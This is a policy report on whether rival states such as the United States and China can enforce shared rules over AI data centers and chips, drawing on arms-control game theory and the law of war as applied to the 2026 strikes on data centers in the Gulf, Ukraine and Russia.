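# Whether Rival States Without Mutual Trust Can Enforce Shared Rules Over AI Infrastructure

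## What is AI infrastructure, and what would hybrid governance of it mean?

AI infrastructure consists of the data centers, AI chips, power supply and network links that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. A few American companies own most of it. Banks, hospitals, ministries and armed forces depend on it, and in 2026 it came under attack in two wars. The United States and China hold the largest shares, compete over it and do not trust each other. The question is whether such states can enforce any shared rules over this infrastructure, and who would enforce them.

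### Inside a data center

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are within about 10 km of each other, share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. Much of that hardware is Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), though Google and Amazon also install chips they design themselves. Developers use the chips to train models and to run the finished models for users (inference). Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data.

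Heyes (2026), in *The Geography and Geopolitics of Hyperscale*, lists what the chips need around them: networking equipment to connect tens of thousands of servers, cooling, backup generators, and physical and cyber security. A site also needs land, a fiber-optic connection, water or another means of cooling, and above all electricity.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, gives an idea of the scale. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts (MW), somewhat more than San Diego's average demand, and that it had cost $35.8 billion. To power the site quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval came faster there. The site holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. This "H100-equivalent" is the usual unit for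 adding up chips of different makes. It is based on each chip's peak speed, so it only roughly reflects performance in practice.

Those figures work out to about $38 million per megawatt. *When data centres become targets*, a World Economic Forum article by Jabbour, cites an industry benchmark of about $11.7 million per megawatt for developing data center capacity in the United States. Chips and servers presumably account for most of the difference. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), also finds that computing equipment makes up the large majority of capital costs. Anyone able to withhold the chips can therefore withhold most of what makes a data center valuable.

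The 96 sites on Epoch AI's list together have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of capacity for computing equipment, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overhead. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 GW. In September 2026, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimated that the list covered 44% of the world's AI compute (computing capacity, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations). The rest was in places that a dedicated team of outsiders had not yet mapped.

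### Owners, tenants and customers

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds roughly a quarter, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. All except Meta run cloud businesses, which rent out computing capacity over a network.

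The companies that build the best-known AI models often rent their computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to its median estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of it on other companies' premises. Anthropic even rents capacity at Colossus 2 from a competitor, SpaceXAI, which trains its own models there.

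Ownership can have several layers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, some of the compute it attributes to a technology company may belong in part to a property developer or outside investors, often through a joint venture, and a data center may also serve as collateral for a loan. A rule addressed to "the owner" could therefore miss the party whose conduct matters, because the company that holds the title may not know what a tenant is training, and the tenant has no say over site security.

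A bank and an army can use the same data center because its machines are general-purpose. A cloud company divides its capacity among customers by software, so one server can check card payments in the morning and sort drone footage in the afternoon with no change to the hardware. The US Defense Department has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a joint contract since 2022, although its most secret work runs in dedicated facilities. Jabbour lists payments, logistics, health care and government services among the civilian uses, and compares the effect of an outage to that of a power cut. Britain announced in 2024 that it would designate data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water, and EU law places special security duties on the companies that run them. Infrastructure that serves both civilian and military purposes is called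 dual-use. Almost every shared rule is harder to write for such infrastructure, because a rule protecting the bank's computing also protects the army's, and inspectors checking military use would also see what the bank is doing.

### Where the compute and the money are

About 72% of the AI compute that entered service since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. These October 2026 estimates, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, rest largely on customs records. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share at less than 5%. Supply is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricating almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

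China is closer to the United States in total data center capacity than in AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's total capacity at more than 24 GW, against 56 GW in the United States. The US lead is therefore a little over two to one, compared with about seven to one in AI compute. China evidently has the buildings and electricity but lacks advanced chips. These figures need caution, though, because the paper also notes that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. Outsiders know little about that capacity without inspections.

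Both the state where a data center stands and the state where its operator is headquartered can claim authority over it, so location alone does not settle who controls it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines who operates 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% by value, while Chinese companies operate 8%, or 5% by value. These figures are rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, Chinese projects are probably undercounted, and the team could not identify any operator for 36% of the value. They still suggest that many governments would have to share authority with the United States over data centers on their own soil. Both the United States and China already have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world.

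Investment in AI infrastructure is growing faster than anyone's rules for it. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026: $220 billion by Amazon, up to $205 billion by Alphabet, about $170 billion by Microsoft, up to $145 billion by Meta and up to $88 billion by SpaceX. These figures cover all capital spending, so the amount going to AI is somewhat smaller. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, leaves out SpaceX and gives a total of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected companies and governments worldwide to put almost $1 trillion into data centers over the year.

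Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* forecasts $139 billion of Chinese AI investment in 2026, double the year before, and puts the Chinese buildout at only 15–20% of the American level. Spending has outpaced income in both countries. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five American companies spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and that some are turning to lenders and investors for the rest. Those lenders now stand to lose money if the buildings are destroyed or chip deliveries stop.

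### Hybrid governance as a division of labor

Hybrid governance is an arrangement in which states, companies and international or technical bodies divide the work of making and enforcing rules. The term has no single founding text, and this report uses it only in this sense. Enforcement means detecting possible breaches, judging whether a rule was broken and by whom, and punishing violators severely enough that they don't gain from the breach.

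Inside a country, one state does nearly all of this through its legislature, regulators, courts and police. No such authority exists between the United States and China, so each job needs an actor that both sides accept, or at least cannot ignore. Different actors could do different jobs. For example, the two governments might set a rule, a technical body might monitor compliance, a joint commission might hear disputes, and a chip supplier might stop deliveries to a violator.

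Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and others, describe three roles for the companies that operate data centers: keeping records, checking whether AI developers honor their commitments on the use of compute, and enforcing regulations. Suppose a customer rents chips for a training run that some rule forbids. The cloud company already meters the customer's use for billing, so it can notice an unusually large job, and it can end the job by closing the account. An outside inspector can't see the customer's use as well or stop the job as quickly.

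But the operator also earns its money from that customer, and it answers to its home government. Beijing has little reason to trust Amazon's report that an American laboratory is keeping to a limit, and Washington would not trust Alibaba's report on a Chinese one. Where the operator is itself the AI developer, as Google is, it would be reporting on its own conduct. Companies can plausibly detect violations and carry out some of the punishment, but it is much less clear that they could judge a dispute between rival states.

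### Three kinds of rule

Rules over AI infrastructure can forbid attacks on data centers, limit what companies build or run in them, or grant or refuse access to chips and cloud services. The four jobs differ for each kind of rule.

A rule against attacks would have covered the Iranian drone strikes that hit Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, which Iranian state media presented as blows to "the enemy's technological infrastructure". Detecting this kind of breach takes no special equipment because the damage is visible. Judging it is harder, because an attacker can reply that the site was serving the enemy's forces. That may well be true, since cloud companies share their machines among customers.

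A limit on what companies build has to be illustrated with a hypothetical example. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no site may have more than 1,000 MW of computing equipment. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest in the world by power, would break the rule at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, at 946 MW, would comply, even though it has over a third more compute, about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents against 818,000. If the cap were instead one million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 would break it and New Carlisle would comply. One advantage of a power cap is that outsiders can estimate a site's megawatts from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Satellite images can't show whether companies are obeying a limit on what they run, such as a ban on training above a certain size.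 The main difficulty with such a limit is detecting violations, and an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit.

Access rules already exist. ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government moved to stop the renting of overseas data centers full of Nvidia hardware, which was a way around its chip export controls. Under this type of rule, one government writes the terms, judges breaches and sets penalties, while the companies that know their customers do much of the checking. The rule is shared only to the extent that host countries and operators cooperate, and it lasts only as long as the government that wrote it wants. In December 2025, for example, President Trump reversed a ban on selling China the H200, then Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip. Heyes reads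 the reversal as reflecting concern about Chinese retaliation.

One argument holds that shared rules over AI infrastructure will come from crisis and commercial need rather than consensus among governments. A shock such as the destruction of a data center makes new rules politically possible, and companies, insurers and lenders with hundreds of billions of dollars at risk then have reason to help enforce them. Even if both happen, a rival state that would gain from cheating still needs a reason not to cheat once the shock has passed.

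## Can rivals keep an agreement without trusting each other?

A state that breaks an agreement may lose more than it gains even if no higher authority punishes it, because the other side can stop complying too. An agreement is self-enforcing when every party keeps it because they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Two rivals may leave each other's satellites alone, without trusting each other, because each expects to lose its own if it shoots one down.

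The satellite case rests on reciprocity, meaning that each side complies as long as the other does. Retaliation can take a different form from the offense, so a government might respond to a secret data center by banning chip sales. Cheating can also damage a state's reputation, and other governments may then refuse to sign agreements with it or insist on stricter terms. Reciprocity and reputation deter cheating only if states care enough about the future, and game theory provides a way to calculate how much is enough.

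### How patient a state must be

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two states each choose to comply or cheat. Each gets R if both comply and P if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets T and the other gets the worst outcome. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. In a single round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

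This changes if the states expect to meet repeatedly with no known last round. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next round relative to the current one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff next round counts for 90% as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds ahead counts for 81%. A government may have a low δ because its leaders are impatient, or because it expects that it will lose power or that the agreement will lapse.

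Suppose each state complies until it catches the other cheating, and from then on always cheats. The threat is believable because a state whose rival is cheating does better by cheating too. Suppose also that a cheat profits for k rounds before retaliation begins. The two options are then worth:

- Complying forever: R/(1 − δ)
- Cheating: [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ), which is T for k rounds and P in every later round

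Complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), which rearranges to:

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The fraction divides what a cheater gains per round before retaliation by how far its payoff falls when retaliation comes.

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. When retaliation comes after one round, a state complies as long as its δ is at least 0.5. When retaliation takes four rounds, δ has to be at least 0.84. Increasing the temptation, T, to 11 raises these thresholds to 0.8 and 0.95.

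Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, with a time lag in place of the k rounds, and adds that uneven deals are harder to enforce. If one state gets 4 from mutual compliance and the other gets 2, instead of 3 each, and retaliation comes after one round, the worse-off state needs a δ of at least 0.75. A freeze on AI compute at today's levels might be uneven in this way, since it would preserve an American lead of about seven to one. China might still comply if having no agreement were worse, because a state with more to lose from a breakdown will accept worse terms.

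### When one breach brings a lasting lead

So far, retaliation has pushed the cheat's payoff down to 1. Suppose instead that cheating brings an advantage that the victim can never fully cancel, so the cheat still gets 3 per round after retaliation. The fraction becomes 2/2, or 1, and no δ below 1 is enough. The cheat gets 5 for a while and then exactly what it would have had by complying, so it has nothing to fear. Partial leads fall in between:

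| Cheat's payoff after retaliation | Lowest δ if retaliation takes 1 round | Lowest δ if it takes 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | none below 1 | none below 1 |

Much therefore depends on whether breaking an AI agreement could bring a lasting lead. A secret training run might bring one if the resulting model helped its owner build the next model faster than anyone else could. If rivals could catch up within months, the first row of the table would be the better guide.

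In the extreme case, the victim can't retaliate at all. Miller (2024) observes in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that a game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one side can eliminate the other. Fearon finds the same difficulty in civil war settlements, where a faction that captures the state can crush its opponents before they can respond.

A milder version of this worry is central to a long dispute over "relative gains". Realists, who see international politics mainly as a contest for power, hold that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if a rival would benefit more. Their liberal opponents assume that states care mostly about their own gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that whether states worry about relative gains depends on the constraints they face rather than on their preferences.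 A rival's extra gain is much more alarming if the rival could turn it into force and profit from using it.

According to Fearon, relative gains block a deal only when the state that gains more can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later and the parties can't divide the benefits in a way that preserves the balance between them. In the trade disputes that realists often cite, he finds little evidence that governments feared extortion or military threats. AI infrastructure is a harder case because armies use it too. If a limit on training favored American companies, Washington could in principle compensate China with more chips, but the chips would also shift the balance.

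The danger of attack also limits how far rivals can disarm. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. A "war constraint" limits their cooperation, because neither can cut its arms so deeply that the other would do better by attacking.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

Patient states may not cooperate as easily as the derivation suggests. Fearon's main argument in 1998 is that patience helps states keep an agreement but can stop them from reaching one. States usually have many possible deals to choose from and disagree about which is best. If they expect the deal to last for decades, getting better terms matters much more than going a year or two without a deal, so each side has reason to wait for the other to give in.

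He models the bargaining as a war of attrition between two states over two possible deals. In one example, a state is 20% better off winning the argument than conceding it. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time in the slowest case the model allows. The same formula gives about 18% if they discount it by only 2% a year. The result depends partly on limiting the choice to two deals. When states can offer any compromise and know each other's position, models usually predict immediate agreement, though long delays can return when each is unsure what the other would accept.

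Fearon reads the early Cold War as a standoff of this kind. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected better terms later. A government that expects to pull ahead in AI could reason the same way.

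Poor monitoring, by contrast, removes the reason to bargain at all. Governments negotiated seriously over nuclear testing in 1963 once they settled on banning tests that each side could detect for itself. If one side resumed testing in the atmosphere, the other would know and could do the same. Once satellites made it possible to count missile launchers, the hard part of the 1972 SALT I agreement was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

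### Why high compliance may prove little

Some scholars of international law think this approach exaggerates the problem of cheating. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others, whom critics call the managerial school, found that states generally comply with treaties although enforcement plays little part. In their view, most breaches come from vague wording, lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic change. They therefore recommend consultation, technical help and openness. They also warn that punishing a minor violation can set off a long series of retaliations.

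In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states usually comply with treaties but dispute that this shows deep cooperation. They compare the inference to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, so they may comply because they signed only what they already meant to do. The authors argue that the important measure is the "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

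They illustrate the link between depth and punishment with a model of two countries whose tariffs both start at 100%. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even endless punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but the pattern arises because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen.

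Arms control offers some support. SALT I froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States had none under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Later treaties went deeper, with START cutting warheads by 40%, but Downs and colleagues doubt that these are clear exceptions, since the Soviet political system was coming to an end. In trade, governments that agreed to deeper cuts in the 1990s also made it much easier for the new World Trade Organization to authorize retaliation. Every estimate of a treaty's depth is rough, because nobody can observe what states would have done without it.

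The same caution would apply to AI. If the United States and China adopted the cap of 1,000 MW per site from the earlier example, near-perfect compliance in the first year would prove very little, because the largest known site exceeds the cap by less than 4%. The test would come when companies wanted to build sites of several thousand megawatts.

### What inspectors see besides violations

Inspections can reveal secret cheating, but an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) calls this the transparency–security trade-off and uses it to explain why rivals so seldom let each other's inspectors in, even though the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

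In one model of arms control, a state might arm and its rival wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, and it has to reveal more if the state could arm quickly or if its new weapons would shift the balance of power sharply. But if monitoring reveals too much, the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement that requires inspections is possible only if they can reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing too much. If the rival can detect cheating well enough with satellites and spies, the two states can avoid this problem by doing without inspections.

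Their model also qualifies the pessimistic result about lasting leads. If monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible, however large the temptation to cheat. The monitoring state could respond at least as well as it could without an agreement, and both states would save the cost of an arms race. In the derivation above, instant retaliation means k = 0, so δ^k = 1 and a state gains nothing by cheating, even when the lead would last.

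Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three historical settings:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting Saddam's opponents. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.
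- **The great powers between the world wars.** They limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count. They reached no agreement on aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections that would have shown how poorly stocked its forces were.
- **The Cold War.** A proposed freeze on nuclear forces failed in 1964, while SALT I succeeded after satellites had improved. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realized that it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

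These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows how important the cases are, not how much spending the trade-off caused. Some officials who complained about inspections also had other motives. Fearon notes that American military objections to monitoring under SALT I were often a cover for disliking the terms. The naval case is also less clear than it looks, because spies could count ships but couldn't determine their tonnage. Downs and colleagues cite historical work showing that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty. Two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the limit.

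Arms control is rare, but hostility alone doesn't rule it out. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, states have agreed to it in tense periods as well as calmer ones. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes how a change of leaders or social unrest can make a deal possible. This is somewhat at odds with the repeated game, in which political instability would lower δ and make an agreement harder to keep.

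AI infrastructure resembles both the warships and the aircraft factories, because a large data center is easy to spot but its use is hard to judge from outside. Inspectors who went inside might see the details of a valuable model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma for states, which want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Between the wars, the great powers could have made cheating easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the loss to civilian life would have been absurdly large. A strict cap on all AI computing would similarly restrict civilian users such as hospitals.

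### Information without coercion

The political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international institutions can make cooperation easier without any power to coerce. In Fearon's summary of Keohane's 1984 book, *After Hegemony*, institutions help states build reputations and find out what others are doing. Clear rules also settle in advance what counts as cheating, since states that disagree about this may punish compliance or excuse a breach. Regular meetings and links between issues give each state more to lose later from cheating now. Member states still carry out any punishment themselves, but the institution helps them know when to do so.

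Miller accepts the list of functions but complains that Keohane and Lisa Martin, in 1995, don't explain how their claim differs from what a realist could say. A more practical objection, suggested by Iraq, is that military rivals can endanger themselves by handing over information. An institution could get around this if its inspectors saw everything but reported only whether a state had complied, somewhat as nuclear safeguards inspectors do. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle. Both sides would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and that the rival's spies hadn't infiltrated them.

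The prospect of discovery can deter some breaches by itself, as Chayes and Chayes argue, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating. Downs and colleagues respond by asking, as the strategist Fred Iklé did in 1961, what happens after detection. The risk of exposure deters cheating mainly because someone may act on what is found.

### What an enforcer must be able to do

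Rivals have to detect and punish cheating before the cheater can gain much from it. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after one month but a commission then debates the evidence for a year, the early detection achieves little. Detection also has to be accurate. In Coe and Vaynman's model, frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

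The penalty for cheating has to outweigh what the cheating state gained, and the enforcer has to be willing to impose it. Downs and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't have to match the offense. Willingness is often harder to secure, since retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute skeptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after opponents have stopped. Similarly, a government that fears counter-retaliation may hesitate to cut off chip sales. A modest penalty that follows automatically could deter more cheating than a severe one that nobody expects to be imposed.

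Enforcement can do little if a single breach decides the contest before the penalty begins. Negotiators can reduce this risk by setting a higher limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. Similarly, a hidden data center would matter less if the agreement let both sides keep large amounts of compute. But a higher limit restrains each side less, so rivals with weak monitoring may be able to enforce only loose rules.

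## What protects data centers from attack, and who enforces it?

Rival powers already share one rule that covers AI infrastructure. The law of war (international humanitarian law) forbids attacks on civilian objects, including data centers that serve only civilians. The rule didn't prevent a series of attacks in 2026. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), an article from a group that studies environmental harm in war, cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks by October 17, with more in the days after. The governments that explained their strikes did so without rejecting the rule, saying that the target was helping the enemy's forces or that the enemy had struck first.

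### The attacks of 2026

Russia fired some of its first cruise missiles of the 2022 invasion at Ukrainian government data centers, but deliberate attacks on commercial ones were new in 2026, according to The Intercept (2026). On February 28 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran fired drones and missiles at neighboring states. On March 1 its drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, describes fires, power outages and further damage from firefighting. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently because a drone hit nearby, so Iran may not have been aiming at it.

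People in the UAE lost access to banking and food delivery apps, and the sites were still not working normally on March 11. In September, Amazon told customers it couldn't restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities. Most customers had recovered using copies stored elsewhere, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

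Iran's own data centers also came under attack. US and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on March 5, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. On March 11 a missile hit another, linked to the state-run Bank Sepah, which held salary records for the army and for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's parallel military force. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says the strike disrupted military pay and, at least for a time, online banking. A Georgia Tech article says the missile apparently came from US or Israeli forces.

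On the same day, an IRGC-affiliated outlet published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, all belonging to American companies. A drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian state media claimed a hit on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day.

The next wave of attacks came in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where Russian strikes in late September damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers as well as telecom equipment. A strike on September 23 disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026).

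Ukraine then attacked Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine along with email, taxi, payment and cloud services. Drones hit its data center at Sasovo on the night of October 7–8, another in the Kaluga region on October 9 and a third in Vladimir on October 11. The Sasovo and Vladimir centers shut down completely. Several modules stopped working at the Kaluga center, and Yandex's shares fell about 4% on the news, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026).

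The three sites, half of Yandex's six, have a combined capacity of about 115 MW. That is roughly an eighth of what the computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw, but the sites housed all three of the company's AI supercomputers. Yandex has not disclosed whether the supercomputers survived. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Russia can't easily replace.

Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers, so the effects spread widely. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, reports that taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors failed. Taxi and food delivery apps also stopped working in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. DIESL cites an estimate that replacing the damaged equipment would take six months, while experts quoted in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's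 AI capabilities* (2026) say months or years. By October 23, Ukrainian drones had also hit a data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and a server farm of the social network VKontakte.

Two rivals that can each destroy the other's data centers might come to leave them alone, as in Fearon's example of spy satellites. Statements in October suggested otherwise. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told reporters, "We always respond in kind." Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. *Пора исследовать методы выведения ЦОД из строя и их защиты* (Рамм, 2026), published in the Russian government's newspaper, called for research into ways of disabling data centers as well as protecting them.

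### When the law allows an attack

The main tests come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it, but its basic rules on targeting bind them as customary law, which rests on the general practice of states. Each side has to follow these rules regardless of who started the war.

Under the law, a data center is either a civilian object or a military objective, and an attacker must first decide which. It is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. According to Just Security, this depends mainly on how an army uses the data center now or plans to use it. Storing intelligence or running a model that helps select targets would count. A contract between the cloud company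 and an army would not, because it doesn't show that the army uses that particular building. It is also not enough that an army trained a model there before the war.

Just Security and *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), agree that a military data center doesn't become civilian because copies of its data exist elsewhere. But Just Security adds that an attack achieves less if the army can carry on from another site.

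On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must presume that a site is civilian. Iranian state television said that the IRGC had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Just Security objects that an attacker must determine a site's role before attacking it.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack even on a military objective if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States disagree about how to apply this rule when civilians and soldiers share a building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count damage to its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many others do count it. This disagreement could determine whether a strike on a data center is lawful, because a drone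 that sets fire to a building will rarely destroy only the military servers.

Harm outside the building counts on both views if it is physical and foreseeable. If an outage cut off critical medical care, the attacker would have to consider the harm to patients. Trouble accessing a bank account wouldn't count unless it led to something like severe hunger. The glucose monitors that failed in Russia could therefore matter more legally than the taxi apps. However, an attacker seldom knows which services depend on a given site. CEOBS adds that very little is known about the pollution from burning data centers, many of which are in populated areas.

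The attacker also has to take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. It might cut off the army's access by hacking, or strike only the part of the site that holds military servers. The same disagreement applies here, because on the American and Israeli view the attacker doesn't have to take precautions for the sake of civilian servers in the same building.

Moffet and Travers read the law more strictly and consider Iran's strikes likely war crimes. They argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate even if an army is using it, because explosives can't single out the military servers. They also suggest that some data centers may deserve the protection the law gives food and water supplies, since software now runs water and desalination systems. Just Security concludes only that the strikes were unlawful if no army was using the Amazon sites or was almost certain to use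 them later, and finds too little public evidence to tell.

### A shared cloud site, step by step

Suppose a cloud company runs a campus of four buildings. In Building 1, an army rents 500 of the 20,000 servers to sort drone footage and choose the next day's targets. A hospital group, a bank and several online shops rent the other 19,500. The army's enemy has intercepted messages that prove all this and is considering a drone strike.

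Building 1 is a military objective because the army is using it to choose targets. The other three buildings are still civilian. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, about Ukrainian strikes on the Russian online retailer, stresses that an attacker has to judge each facility rather than the company that owns it. Some lawyers would also assess Building 1's structure, servers and data separately, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* recommends, though a drone strike would probably damage all of them.

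The enemy then has to weigh the advantage of disrupting the next day's targeting against the expected harm. On either view, that includes injuries to the company's staff and to patients who would foreseeably suffer without their records. On the ICRC's view, it also includes the 19,500 civilian servers. If the harm isn't excessive and no feasible alternative would spare more civilians, the enemy may attack. Different facts could change the answer:

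| Changed fact | Effect on the legal answer |
|---|---|
| The army stores only the personnel files of civilian park rangers | Building 1 is a civilian object |
| The army trained a model there last year and has left for good | Building 1 is a civilian object |
| The enemy knows only that the company has a contract with the army | The enemy must presume that Building 1 is civilian |
| The army can switch to copies at other sites within minutes | Building 1 is still a military objective, but the advantage is small and civilian harm more easily becomes excessive |
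| The hospitals can switch to a backup at once | The expected harm is smaller and the attack is easier to justify |
| The enemy can lock the army out by hacking | On the ICRC's view, the enemy must do that instead if it works as well |
| The army's servers stand alone in Building 4 | Only Building 4 is a military objective |

Outsiders can see almost none of these facts. The company knows which customers rent which machines, and the army knows what it is running on them, but both usually have reasons to keep this secret. Other governments may be unable to judge whether a strike was lawful, even with clear pictures of the damage.

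The Bank Sepah case is uncertain even though the bank's military connection is public. Soldiers' pay is more closely tied to fighting than park rangers' files are, but whether delaying that pay gives an enemy a definite military advantage is debatable. The strike also disrupted banking for civilians.

### How Russia and Ukraine justified their strikes

Russia said that the Ukrainian data centers were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. This claim is relevant because the legal test depends on military use. It is also plausible in general, since DIESL notes that Ukrainian forces reportedly use internet connections for some tactical communications. But Russia would still need evidence about each site.

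Zelensky gave a different reason, that Ukraine was responding to Russia's past and continuing attacks on its data centers. But retaliation alone doesn't make the strikes lawful. Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine also has to show that the Yandex sites were military objectives. Zelensky made that kind of argument about Russian warehouses earlier in the year, saying that they supplied parts for drones, according to an article in Just Security.

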